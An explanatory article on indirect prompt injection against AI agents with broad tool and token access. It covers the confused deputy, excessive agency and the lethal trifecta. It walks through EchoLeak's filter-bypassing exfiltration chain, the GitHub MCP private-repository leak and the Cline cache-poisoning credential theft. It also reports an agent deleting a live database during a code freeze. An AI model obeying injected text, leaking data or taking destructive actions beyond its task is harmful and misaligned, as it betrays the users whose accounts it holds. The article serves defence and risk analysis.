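# Prompt injection in AI agents with broad tool and token access, and why larger models do not solve it

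## How an AI agent works and how an injected instruction reaches it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts an instruction in text that will end up in the model's input, so that the model does what the attacker wants instead of what the developer or user asked for. A chatbot with no connection to anything else will usually just give a wrong or embarrassing answer. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on the results, so the same attack can make it send a message, change a file or run a command.

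Suppose a user asks an AI assistant in their office account to summarise their unread mail each morning. The assistant's credential lets it read and send mail and also covers the shared files and the calendar, but the summary uses only the permission to read mail. Anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the assistant by sending an email.

### The agent loop

The model itself does one thing: it takes in a sequence of text, sometimes with images, and produces more text. Everything else is the work of the harness, the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. A mail assistant can run on the same cycle:

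1. The harness assembles the input: standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's new request.
2. The model reads all of it and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as "list the unread messages".
3. If the model requested a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the output to the input.
4. The harness sends the longer input back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user.

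One user request can take the agent through this loop many times. Bolin mentions that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of the field by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), includes in its definition of an agentic system that a human checks the work far less often than the system acts.

On each pass, the Codex harness sends the model the whole conversation again instead of relying on a copy stored on the server. It adds new text after the earlier input, which stays unchanged, so the model still sees on the twentieth pass whatever a tool returned on the second. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version only when the text approaches the model's size limit, and that version may leave out any given sentence.

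This persistence helps an attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) found that in most of their tests an injected instruction kept steering the model for the rest of the session. When they gave a test assistant a small long-term memory, the injection caused it to save part of the injected text there. In a new session, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, and then it followed the injected instruction again.

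### Tools, access tokens and scope

A tool is a function that the harness lets the model call. The harness gives the model each tool's name, a short description in plain language, and a list of the values the model has to fill in. Codex's tools include one for running commands on the user's computer, one for searching the web, and any others the user has connected, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

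The model writes a request to use a tool, and the harness, not the model, carries it out. A request to send mail, for instance, contains the name of the mail-sending tool, a recipient, a subject and a body. To carry out requests on a private mailbox, the harness needs an access token, a credential that lets its holder use an account or service. ("Token" alone can also mean one of the small units of text that a model processes.) Each access token has a scope, which is the list of operations and resources it permits. One access token might allow only reading mail, while the assistant in the example holds one that also allows sending mail, opening shared files and editing the calendar.

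When a request arrives, the mail service checks that the access token is valid and that its scope covers the operation. The request does not show whether the user dictated the message or a stranger's text led the agent to send it, since either way it comes from the right harness with the right credential. An attacker stands to gain the agent's authority, meaning everything the agent can read, change or send with all its tools and access tokens together.

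### What the model sees

The context is all the text and images that the model receives before it produces its next output. During context assembly, the harness selects what to include and sets its form and labels. In Codex, the context starts with a system message, the tool definitions and general instructions for the model. It then includes a description of the sandbox, any standing instructions from the user, a note on the current folder, and finally the user's request.

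Most of these pieces carry a role label, which indicates how much weight the model should give the text. Bolin lists four roles in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant, the last for the model's own earlier messages. Codex marks tool results by returning them as a separate type of item, each with an identifier that links it to the call that produced it. Other interfaces mark them with a role named "tool".

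These labels do not reliably show who wrote the text. Codex puts the user label on the note about the current folder, which the harness writes, and on standing instructions that it gathers from several places. The tool label is even less specific. It correctly marks a batch of mail as output from the mail-reading tool, but the batch may contain a message from the user's manager next to one from a stranger. The labels also do not keep data separate from instructions. Both reach a language model through the same channel, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology points out in its classification of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025), and models do not reliably tell them apart.

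Untrusted content is any material in the context that someone other than the user or developer could have written. For a mail assistant, that is nearly the whole inbox. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes an email-reading tool as a perfect source of such content, because an attacker can simply email the user.

### Direct injection, jailbreaking and indirect injection

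Prompt injection first drew wide attention in 2022, in products much simpler than agents. Developers were building these products on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by joining a fixed instruction, such as a request to translate, to whatever the customer typed. In September, Riley Goodside published examples in which the text to be translated contained an order to disregard the task. GPT-3 followed the order, even after he added a warning to the fixed instruction that the text might contain such an order.

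A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A Twitter user had already written of a "prompt-injection attack" in May, but Willison's post made the term popular. He took it from SQL injection, an old flaw in programs that build database commands by joining strings, which lets a visitor type a command into a box meant for a name. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

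In Goodside's examples, the attacker types into the application himself. NIST calls this direct prompt injection. The attacker is the system's main user, and his text comes after instructions that deserve more trust, such as the system prompt, the developer's standing description of what the model is for. The attack usually harms whoever runs the application. In the same month, for example, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot began replying automatically to posts about remote work, and strangers got it to publish its own instructions and make threats.

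Jailbreaking also starts with the user, who wants the model to produce something its maker has trained or instructed it to refuse. NIST classifies it as a direct attack. It harms the people the output is used against and the reputation of the company that made the model. Many people call this "prompt injection", which Willison (2024) complained about in a post on the difference. His later essay says the distinction matters in practice because developers who confuse the terms tend to dismiss injection, since a model that recites a dangerous recipe embarrasses its vendor and not them.

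In indirect prompt injection, a third party with no access to the application places instructions in content that the agent will read while working for someone else. NIST observes that the person harmed is in many cases the main user. In the mail example, a user who tricks their own assistant gains little, because they could already read and send everything in the account, whereas a stranger gains the use of an account they could not otherwise enter. The stranger also does not need to overcome refusal training about weapons or drugs, because forwarding a file is an ordinary request.

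An attack can be both a jailbreak and indirect, because "jailbreak" refers to getting past a restriction and "indirect" refers to where the text came from. For example, Greshake and colleagues used jailbreaking text in an indirect attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, to make it give false summaries of search results.

Greshake and colleagues named indirect injection in February 2023, before most of the products it now affects existed. They described how an attacker can email the instructions, hide them in a passage that a user will copy and paste, or plant them on a web page or in a code repository and wait for a model to retrieve them. A short injection can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. To test Bing Chat, they put instructions in a web page's HTML comments, which browsers do not display, and the model followed them when it read the page. They noticed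 that Bing's filters blocked some text when a user typed it but not when it arrived this way. On GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, the injection worked in small examples but lost much of its effect in larger programs.

In one of their tests, they built an application similar to the mail assistant, using GPT-4 to read mail, look up the address book and send messages. An injection in an incoming email led it to read the address book and send the same injection to the user's contacts, where other assistants might read it. The mailbox was a mock-up with prepared contents, and they did not report how often such attacks worked, so the test showed that the attack was possible but not how likely it was to succeed.

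### One hostile email, from arrival to tool call

The attacker begins the attack on the office assistant by emailing the user, without stealing a password or breaking into any system. The message arrives with the user's other unread mail and may look like a supplier's newsletter. It contains a passage addressed to whatever software will process it, possibly in a form that the mail program does not display.

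The next morning the user asks for the summary. The harness assembles the context, which so far contains only text from the developer and the user. The model requests the unread messages. The harness attaches the access token to the request, the mail service returns, say, twelve messages, and the harness appends them to the context as a tool result. The context now contains the hostile passage, a few thousand words after the user's request.

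The attack fails if, on the next pass, the model only writes the summary, perhaps with a remark that one message looks suspicious. If the model instead treats the passage as part of its task, it outputs a tool call that the user never asked for, such as a search of the shared files for a contract. The harness runs the search because it is a valid request for a tool on the list and the access token's scope covers shared files. The contract is then added to the context. On the following pass, the model requests a message to an outside address with the contract's text in the body, and the harness sends it using the same access token. Security researchers call this exfiltration, which means sending private data to a place the attacker can read.

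After that, the model can still produce the summary. The user reads about eleven real messages and a newsletter, and has little reason to suspect anything unless they check the sent folder. The mail service, the access token and the harness all worked as intended. The failure occurred when the model treated a stranger's sentence as an instruction, and the damage depends on what the assistant could access.

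OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes nearly the same scenario as a hypothetical: a user asks the company's browser agent to summarise unread mail, and a hostile message gets the agent to forward tax documents. It also reports a case from OpenAI's own testing. A planted email directed the agent to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. A second model, trained by OpenAI to search for such attacks, devised this one. It could rehearse each attempt in a simulator and read the target's private reasoning, an advantage that outside attackers would not normally have. OpenAI then used the attack to strengthen the agent's defences. The case is good evidence that an attack can run from planted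 email to sent message in a real product, but it does not show how often that would happen.

Researchers measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted under a stated test. The test has to specify the agent, its tools, the attacks and what counts as success. In the mail example, a tester who counts the unwanted file search as a success will report a higher rate than one who counts only contracts that leave the account. An early benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, summarised by Syed and colleagues, put 1,054 test cases to 30 agents with tools. The attacks succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4, and more often when the testers reinforced the injected instruction. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result cannot replace a test of current models.

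## What broad access adds to the danger

An attack success rate estimates how often an attacker can hijack an agent, that is, get it to carry out the attacker's instructions. It does not measure the resulting damage. A model that obeys one injection in four is a nuisance if it can only write summaries, but it becomes a serious problem once it can also open the company's contracts and send mail.

### Chance and harm

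The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them. If p is the probability that someone hijacks an agent in a given year, and H is the average loss when that happens, then

expected loss = p × H

In an invented example, an office assistant has a 2% chance each year of a successful prompt injection (p), which would cause £500,000 of harm (H). The expected loss is £10,000 a year. Better training that halves p reduces this to £5,000. If removing access to shared files instead cuts H to £20,000, the expected loss falls to £400, even though the model is just as vulnerable as before.

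A limit on H is also much easier to set than a limit on p. The value of p depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, and testers can only sample it. The limit on H depends on which accounts the agent can use and what its access tokens permit, which a developer can list before any attack.

The formula is still a rough guide. It treats a 1% chance of losing £1 million as equal to a 10% chance of losing £100,000, although only the larger loss might bankrupt a small firm. It also leaves out harm to other people, such as contacts who receive fraudulent mail from the user's address, unless H includes it. The two quantities tend to rise together. A web-browsing tool raises p because it gives attackers another place to put text, and it raises H because a web request can carry data out. Attackers also have more reason to put effort into attacking an agent with more authority.

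### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records.

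A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records. The customer had no permission to do this himself, but he got the compiler to do it for him.

The compiler could not refuse to write debugging output to that directory, because some users had legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the list with every new one. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given request. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities,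 which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

An agent that obeys a hostile email is in a similar position. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent security, says that the agent is authorised but the use is not intended. *Silent Egress* (2026), which examines data leaks through web content, points out an important difference: in the older cases, it was unclear which principal, meaning which person or program, the deputy was acting for. With a hijacked agent, the doubt is about what the principal wanted. The office assistant uses only its user's authority, so a command for choosing between two sources of authority would not have helped. The harness could correctly declare that it was acting for the user while it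 sent the contract to a stranger. Capabilities would help only if something other than the model decided which ones each task received.

Researchers define "confused deputy attack" differently. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) limits the term to cases where the user lacks a permission that the agent has. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and the agent fetches them with its own administrative access. The database could stop this by checking the employee's permissions instead of the agent's. That check would not stop the hostile email, because the user is allowed to read the contract. The broader definition is more useful for indirect injection, where the person without permission is the stranger who wrote the text.

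The problem gets harder when one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains a request to make a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without the restriction that the job was read-only. The payment service accepts the request because the finance agent has a valid credential, and it cannot tell that the user authorised only a summary.

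### Ambient authority and excessive agency

The Tymshare compiler had ambient authority. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro define this as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a building without keys, where each door opens by itself for the right people. On Unix, for example, a program opening a file supplies the file's name but no credential. The operating system checks the program's permissions and allows or refuses the request.

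The office assistant works in much the same way. The harness attaches the access token and the model never selects it, so the assistant has permission to send on every pass through the loop, even on mornings when its task is only to read.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance for developers, calls a related weakness "excessive agency". OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused the output. It lists three root causes:

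- **Excessive functionality:** the agent has tools, or functions within tools, that the task does not need. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may install an extension that can also change and delete them, or may leave a tool connected after a trial.
- **Excessive permissions:** a tool has more access to other systems than it needs. One that only reads from a database may log in with an identity that can also insert, update and delete records.
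- **Excessive autonomy:** the agent carries out high-impact actions without anyone checking them, such as deleting a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

The office assistant has all three. It has a tool for sending mail although its task is to summarise, its access token covers files and a calendar that the summary does not use, and the harness sends messages without showing them to the user. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that long-lasting permissions increase the danger, as overly broad ones do.

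Because the definition covers any cause, cutting excessive agency also limits the damage when a model makes a mistake. This is a practical reason to reduce H even where nobody expects an attack.

OWASP (2026) moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in its ranking of risks to applications built on language models, and kept prompt injection first. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. This may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried. The evidence on excessive agency looks firmer. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which backs the project, says expert opinion and the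 incident record agree most clearly on this risk. The two categories overlap, though, since an injection can trigger an incident that excessive permissions then make worse.

### When an access token permits more than the tools suggest

A developer who checks only an agent's list of tools may misjudge what the agent can do. The list shows what the harness offers the model, but the service accepts whatever the access token permits, and the two can differ widely.

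Suppose the developer gives the office assistant a single tool, for reading mail, but keeps the access token that also allows sending. As long as the model can act only through that tool, an injection cannot make it send anything. The developer then adds a shell, a tool that runs any command on the computer. The model can now write a command that contacts the mail service directly. If the command can read the token, for example from a configuration file, it can include the token in a request to send mail, and the service will accept the request even though the assistant has no dedicated tool for sending.

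OWASP uses the shell as its example of an open-ended tool. A developer may add one only so the agent can save its output to a file, but the agent can then run any other shell command too. Miller and colleagues explain that common operating systems assign permissions to user accounts, not to each running copy of a program. Without a sandbox, a command the agent runs can normally open any file its user can open.

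Those files include stored credentials. In remarks from March 2026 reposted on the website Ftrain, Willison counts environment variables containing API keys as private data that an agent may be able to reach. (An environment variable is a named setting that the operating system passes to a program, and an API key is a credential for a service.) Willison also describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which a poisoned web page led Google's Antigravity coding tool to collect credentials and send them out.

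An attacker who has copied the access token no longer needs the agent. *Delegation Without Trust* lists this as a separate threat from the confused deputy, because the attacker replays the token from somewhere else. The harness cannot refuse or record those requests, since they never pass through it. The attacker can use all the access the token grants until the token expires or someone revokes it.

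Some tools also connect with an identity that has more access than the user. OWASP gives the example of a tool that is meant to read the current user's documents but logs in through an account with access to everyone's. A developer reading the tool's description would have no reason to suspect this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. For an agent with a shell, a careful estimate of H must therefore start from the scope of every access token its commands can read.

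### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Listing every permission is slow, so two simpler tests have become popular. One is the "lethal trifecta", Willison's term for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines all three. Each is common and useful, and a single email tool can supply the first two.

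External communication is the hardest of the three to recognise. Willison calls the channels "almost limitless", because any tool that can make a web request can include stolen information in it. Loading an image is enough, and so is showing a link that the user clicks. He notes that vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by closing such a channel. They cannot do this for a user who connects tools from several sources through MCP, where one tool may supply the private data and another may send it out. In a later post, Willison says that the only reliable way to prevent this class of attack is to remove one of the three, and that external communication is generally the easiest to remove.

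Meta's test draws on this idea and on an older rule for browser code. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes that rule, which dates from 2019. It tells programmers on Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same pattern to agents. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

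- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant much like the one in the office example. The version without A reads mail only from trusted senders. The version without B runs in a test environment with no sensitive data. The version without C can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each version limits what an attacker gains by fooling the model, though the model is as easy to fool as before.

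### Hard cases

The two tests give different results for an agent that can destroy data but cannot leak it. If the office assistant can delete messages and overwrite shared files but cannot send anything out, it lacks the full trifecta. Nobody can use it to steal a contract, but a hostile email could still make it erase one. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the trifecta covers only theft and praises Meta's rule for including changes of state. Under that rule, the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision.

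Willison soon found a problem with Meta's rule as well. Its diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", but he objected that untrustworthy inputs (A) and the ability to change state (C) can together do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter to its user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

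Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but it leaves the developer with a difficult judgement. For example, an agent might read comments from the public and edit a company's public help pages. A developer might decide that it lacks B because it handles no secrets. But an attacker could use it to replace the support telephone number with their own, so the help pages are a sensitive system, and the rule works only if the developer recognises this beforehand.

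Removing A is also harder than it sounds. Meta suggests close friends as an example of trustworthy senders, but an injection that spreads through an address book, as in the 2023 test by Greshake and colleagues, comes from someone the victim knows. A trusted sender can also forward a stranger's text without reading it closely.

An agent without C may still be able to send data out through a channel that its designers overlooked. Meta's example of this type is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private information. It asks for confirmation before any booking or payment, and it may not visit web addresses that it has constructed itself, because it could put private data into them. Confirmation works only if the user checks each request, and Meta concedes that people may approve a warning blindly. A hijacked agent can also give the user false information, which Meta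 treats as a less serious outcome that its rule does not address. Yet a user could lose money by paying an invoice with a false account number from the agent's summary.

Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the web with A and C, then switch permanently to internal systems with its communication disabled. Any injection it picked up on the web may still be in its context. Disabling communication would stop the agent from sending internal data out, but it could still damage those systems if it kept permission to write to them. To be safe, the switch has to remove both parts of C, external communication and write access.

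Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Neither test measures how much damage an attack could do, so an agent that can access one old newsletter may get the same result as one that can access every contract in the company.

### Counting the paths in the mail assistant

Counting the possible routes for stolen data shows what each permission adds. Suppose the office assistant can read four private sources: the mailbox, the shared files, the calendar and the contact list. It also has three ways to send data out: sending an email, inviting an outside address to a calendar event with the data in the description, or putting an image in the summary. If the image is stored on the attacker's server, its web address can contain the data, and the server receives that address when the user's mail program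 loads the image.

Data from any source can leave through any channel, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 exfiltration routes. Suppose the access token also allows three destructive actions: deleting mail, overwriting shared files and cancelling appointments. The table shows how the counts change with the assistant's access.

| Change to the assistant | Private sources | Outward channels | Exfiltration routes | Destructive actions |
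|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Remove the shared files | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Remove mail sending | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Remove all outward channels | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Add a chat service that outsiders can read | 5 | 4 | 20 | 3 |

The chat service adds eight routes because it both holds private data and can send data out. An agent's exposure can therefore grow quickly as a user connects more tools, even if each new one looks harmless.

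An attacker needs only one route, so an assistant with eight routes is not necessarily a third safer than one with twelve. A stranger who wants the contract can use a calendar invitation if email is unavailable. The big improvement comes when no routes remain, which is why Willison recommends removing one part of the trifecta completely.

Reaching zero requires a complete list of the channels. A shared folder is an outward channel if someone outside the company can read it, because the assistant can copy a private message into a file there. Someone who audits only the tools that send things would miss this folder.

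Even with all the outward channels removed, the three destructive actions remain. A hostile email can still make the assistant cancel the week's appointments or delete a customer's complaint. Small changes may be worse than deletions because people take longer to notice them. If the assistant changes a supplier's bank details in a shared spreadsheet, the company may pay the attacker even though no data has left the account. Preventing this requires removing write permission or having someone approve each change before the harness makes it.

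## Incidents in which the agent's own access did the damage

The office assistant in the examples so far is invented, but researchers have carried out much the same theft against Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. The Copilot case and the GitHub case after it are research demonstrations, in which the people who found the weakness built and published a working attack and reported no victims. The Cline case includes a real attack, in which an unknown person used a stolen credential to publish software under a company's name.

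### EchoLeak: a research demonstration

To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches their mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and the harness adds the passages it finds to the context. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found that a stranger could steal some of this data by sending the employee an email. The team named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) gives the team's account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

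Copilot could read anything the user could read. Because it could not send email, the researchers had to bypass several safeguards in turn to get data out another way.

Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a model trained to detect injected instructions. The researchers addressed their email to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier let it through. Ravia points out that such an email is inherently hard to detect because it reads like ordinary instructions for its recipient.

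The email also had to turn up in Copilot's search. Many such systems convert each passage of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the user's question. An email about one subject would come up for only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with many sections. Each section repeated the same instructions under a heading on a common office subject, such as leave or onboarding. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

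The instructions directed the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from answers, but it missed links in a less common format. The researchers used this format for an image, which the browser loads without a click. Copilot's page accepted images only from a list of approved domains, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address passed to it. The browser requested the image through Teams, which fetched the attacker's address and so sent the data in it to the attacker's server.

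A further instruction kept the email out of the sources that Copilot cited. The user might have noticed a broken image, but would have had nothing to connect it with a message from outside. The attack was "zero-click" in that the user did not have to open the email or follow a link, but the user still had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into the context.

Nobody has confirmed any harm. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none" in the entry published by GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. In the same entry, Microsoft rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and NIST rates it at 7.5, partly because only Microsoft judged that the damage could extend beyond Copilot itself. An attacker could have taken anything in the model's context, including the chat history and the files Copilot had retrieved.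 That is less than everything the user could open, although an email that matched many questions could have collected a little each time.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to steal data from a production system. The theft took place only in the researchers' tests. The case is strong evidence that an attacker could defeat four safeguards in one chained attack, but it does not show that criminals were doing so.

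Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and customers did not have to do anything. Before the fix, Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot has since begun to strip images and links in the less common format from incoming outside content.

Blocking the images alone would have stopped the automatic leak, but an attacker could still have used an ordinary link and hoped the user clicked it. Stopping both versions would have required barring Copilot from putting mail from outside the organisation into the same context as internal files. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping them separate. That would be a considerable loss, because employees often want an assistant to compare a customer's email with the company's own records.

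### The GitHub MCP server: a research demonstration

Microsoft had to work on its filters for months to fix EchoLeak, but an agent with enough access can leak data even when the software around it has no bugs. GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public repository, a post that reports a bug or suggests a change. GitHub's official MCP server gives an agent tools for reading repositories and issues and for proposing changes to the code.

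Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes a test by two of the company's researchers. They set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and one public one, a simple Pacman game. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, running the model Claude 4 Opus. Then they opened an issue on the public repository that looked like a suggestion for giving the project's author more recognition.

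Acting as the account's owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the hostile issue, then read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public repository. A pull request is a proposed code change, and anyone can read one on a public repository. This one revealed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

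The MCP server could reach the private repositories because it works through the user's account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. One access token covered both the public and the private repositories, so GitHub received valid requests from an authorised user. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* notes that this one server supplied the whole lethal trifecta. Noma Security examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and agent "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job. Half of the servers that could communicate externally also had the other two parts of the trifecta, exposure to untrusted content and access to sensitive data, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026).

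Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, so the owner had a chance to stop the attack. The researchers told DevClass (*Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*) that developers could avoid the problem by checking each action, but they suspected that many users choose "Always Allow" instead. An owner who had chosen that setting would have seen the leak only afterwards, in the pull request.

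Invariant Labs reported no harm to anyone outside the test, and no central fix followed. The researchers say the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub could not patch the problem on its side. They recommend giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs and using software outside the model to enforce a fixed rule that refuses any call to a second repository in the same session. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, but the case for the rule does not depend on that product. In the demonstration, the agent opened the public repository first, so the rule would have refused its request to read a private one. A developer who wants the agent to copy a correction from one project to another would have to drop the rule or make an exception.

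The leak depended on the agent's read access to the private repositories, although the owner had asked only about issues on a public one. If the agent's access token had covered only that public repository, the same hostile issue might still have produced a strange pull request, but the agent would have had no private data to put in it.

### Cline: a real attack with an uncertain entry point

Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose makers have announced 5 million installations. On 21 December 2025 they added an AI agent to their GitHub repository to sort and answer new issues. In *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, Rizwan (2026) says that any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands.

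Security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this within days. Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the harness copied each issue's title straight into the model's instructions. In a copy of the repository, Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and included an instruction to install a piece of software first. Installing it ran a script Khan had chosen, which the model had no chance to inspect. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, complied every time, though Khan does not say how many attempts there were.

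On paper the agent had little authority. Its GitHub access token allowed it to read the code and write on issues, and the only secret directly within its reach was an API key for the model. The danger came from a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that automated jobs can start faster. The issue-sorting job shared this cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. Khan described how an attacker could get from one to the other:

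1. Use the hijacked agent's shell to fill the cache until GitHub discards the genuine files.
2. Store altered files in their place.
3. Wait for the nightly job to load the altered files and run the attacker's code.
4. Copy the publishing credentials that the nightly job holds.

Those credentials were for test versions, but they also worked for ordinary releases, because the services that distribute Cline linked each credential to the publisher or the software package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both. A developer who audited only the agent's own access token would not have found this problem.

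Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company several more times. Cline acted only when he published his findings on 9 February. Within half an hour it had removed the agent and begun to replace its credentials. But staff deleted the wrong access token for npm, the service from which developers install Cline's command-line program, and left the exposed one active. The management page they used to check their work showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and he passed this on to Cline. The company replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

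On 17 February someone used the surviving access token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only changes were the version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

The confirmed harm is that developers who installed Cline in those eight hours also got software they had not asked for. Rizwan says that nobody took user data and that the attacker did not alter Cline's more widely used code editor extensions. OSV's public advisory on the release, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), includes both a finding by Amazon's scanning service that the package contained malicious code and a GitHub advisory that calls OpenClaw non-malicious. Rizwan also says that OpenClaw poses no security risk. This seems generous for an AI agent installed without users' knowledge, although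 installing an agent is not the same as running it. The attacker could have used the same access token to distribute a password-stealing program.

The credential theft and the unauthorised release were a real attack, which probably began with a prompt injection, though this is not proven. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Rizwan explains how the flaw exposed the access token but does not show how the attacker obtained it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) treats the prompt injection as established, but the evidence better supports the wording in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, which says that the actor "reportedly" exploited prompt injection.

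Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. It also no longer keeps a long-lived npm access token. Any future agent that handles issues will have read access but no shell.

Removing the agent's shell access would have stopped the attack that Khan described. Without the shell and the tools for changing files, which Khan would also have removed, a hostile title could have led to a misleading reply on an issue but not to the publishing credentials. Rizwan concludes that giving a model a shell in a job that reads untrusted input amounts to giving every GitHub user a shell. If the intruder got in some other way, removing the agent's shell would not have helped. Keeping the nightly job away from the shared cache would have protected the credentials from anyone who tampered with the cache, however they did it.

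### Later and related cases

Other researchers have found the same pattern in other products. In ForcedLeak, which Help Net Security also describes, an attacker submitted hostile text through a public enquiry form on a company's website. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the enquiry, the agent looked up sensitive customer records and leaked them through an image address, much as in EchoLeak. In DockerDash, the hostile text was in a software package's descriptive data, and an assistant that inspected the package ran the attacker's commands on the developer's computer. The same article describes a loss that involved no attacker, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with more than 1,200 executives' records during a period when nobody was supposed to change anything.

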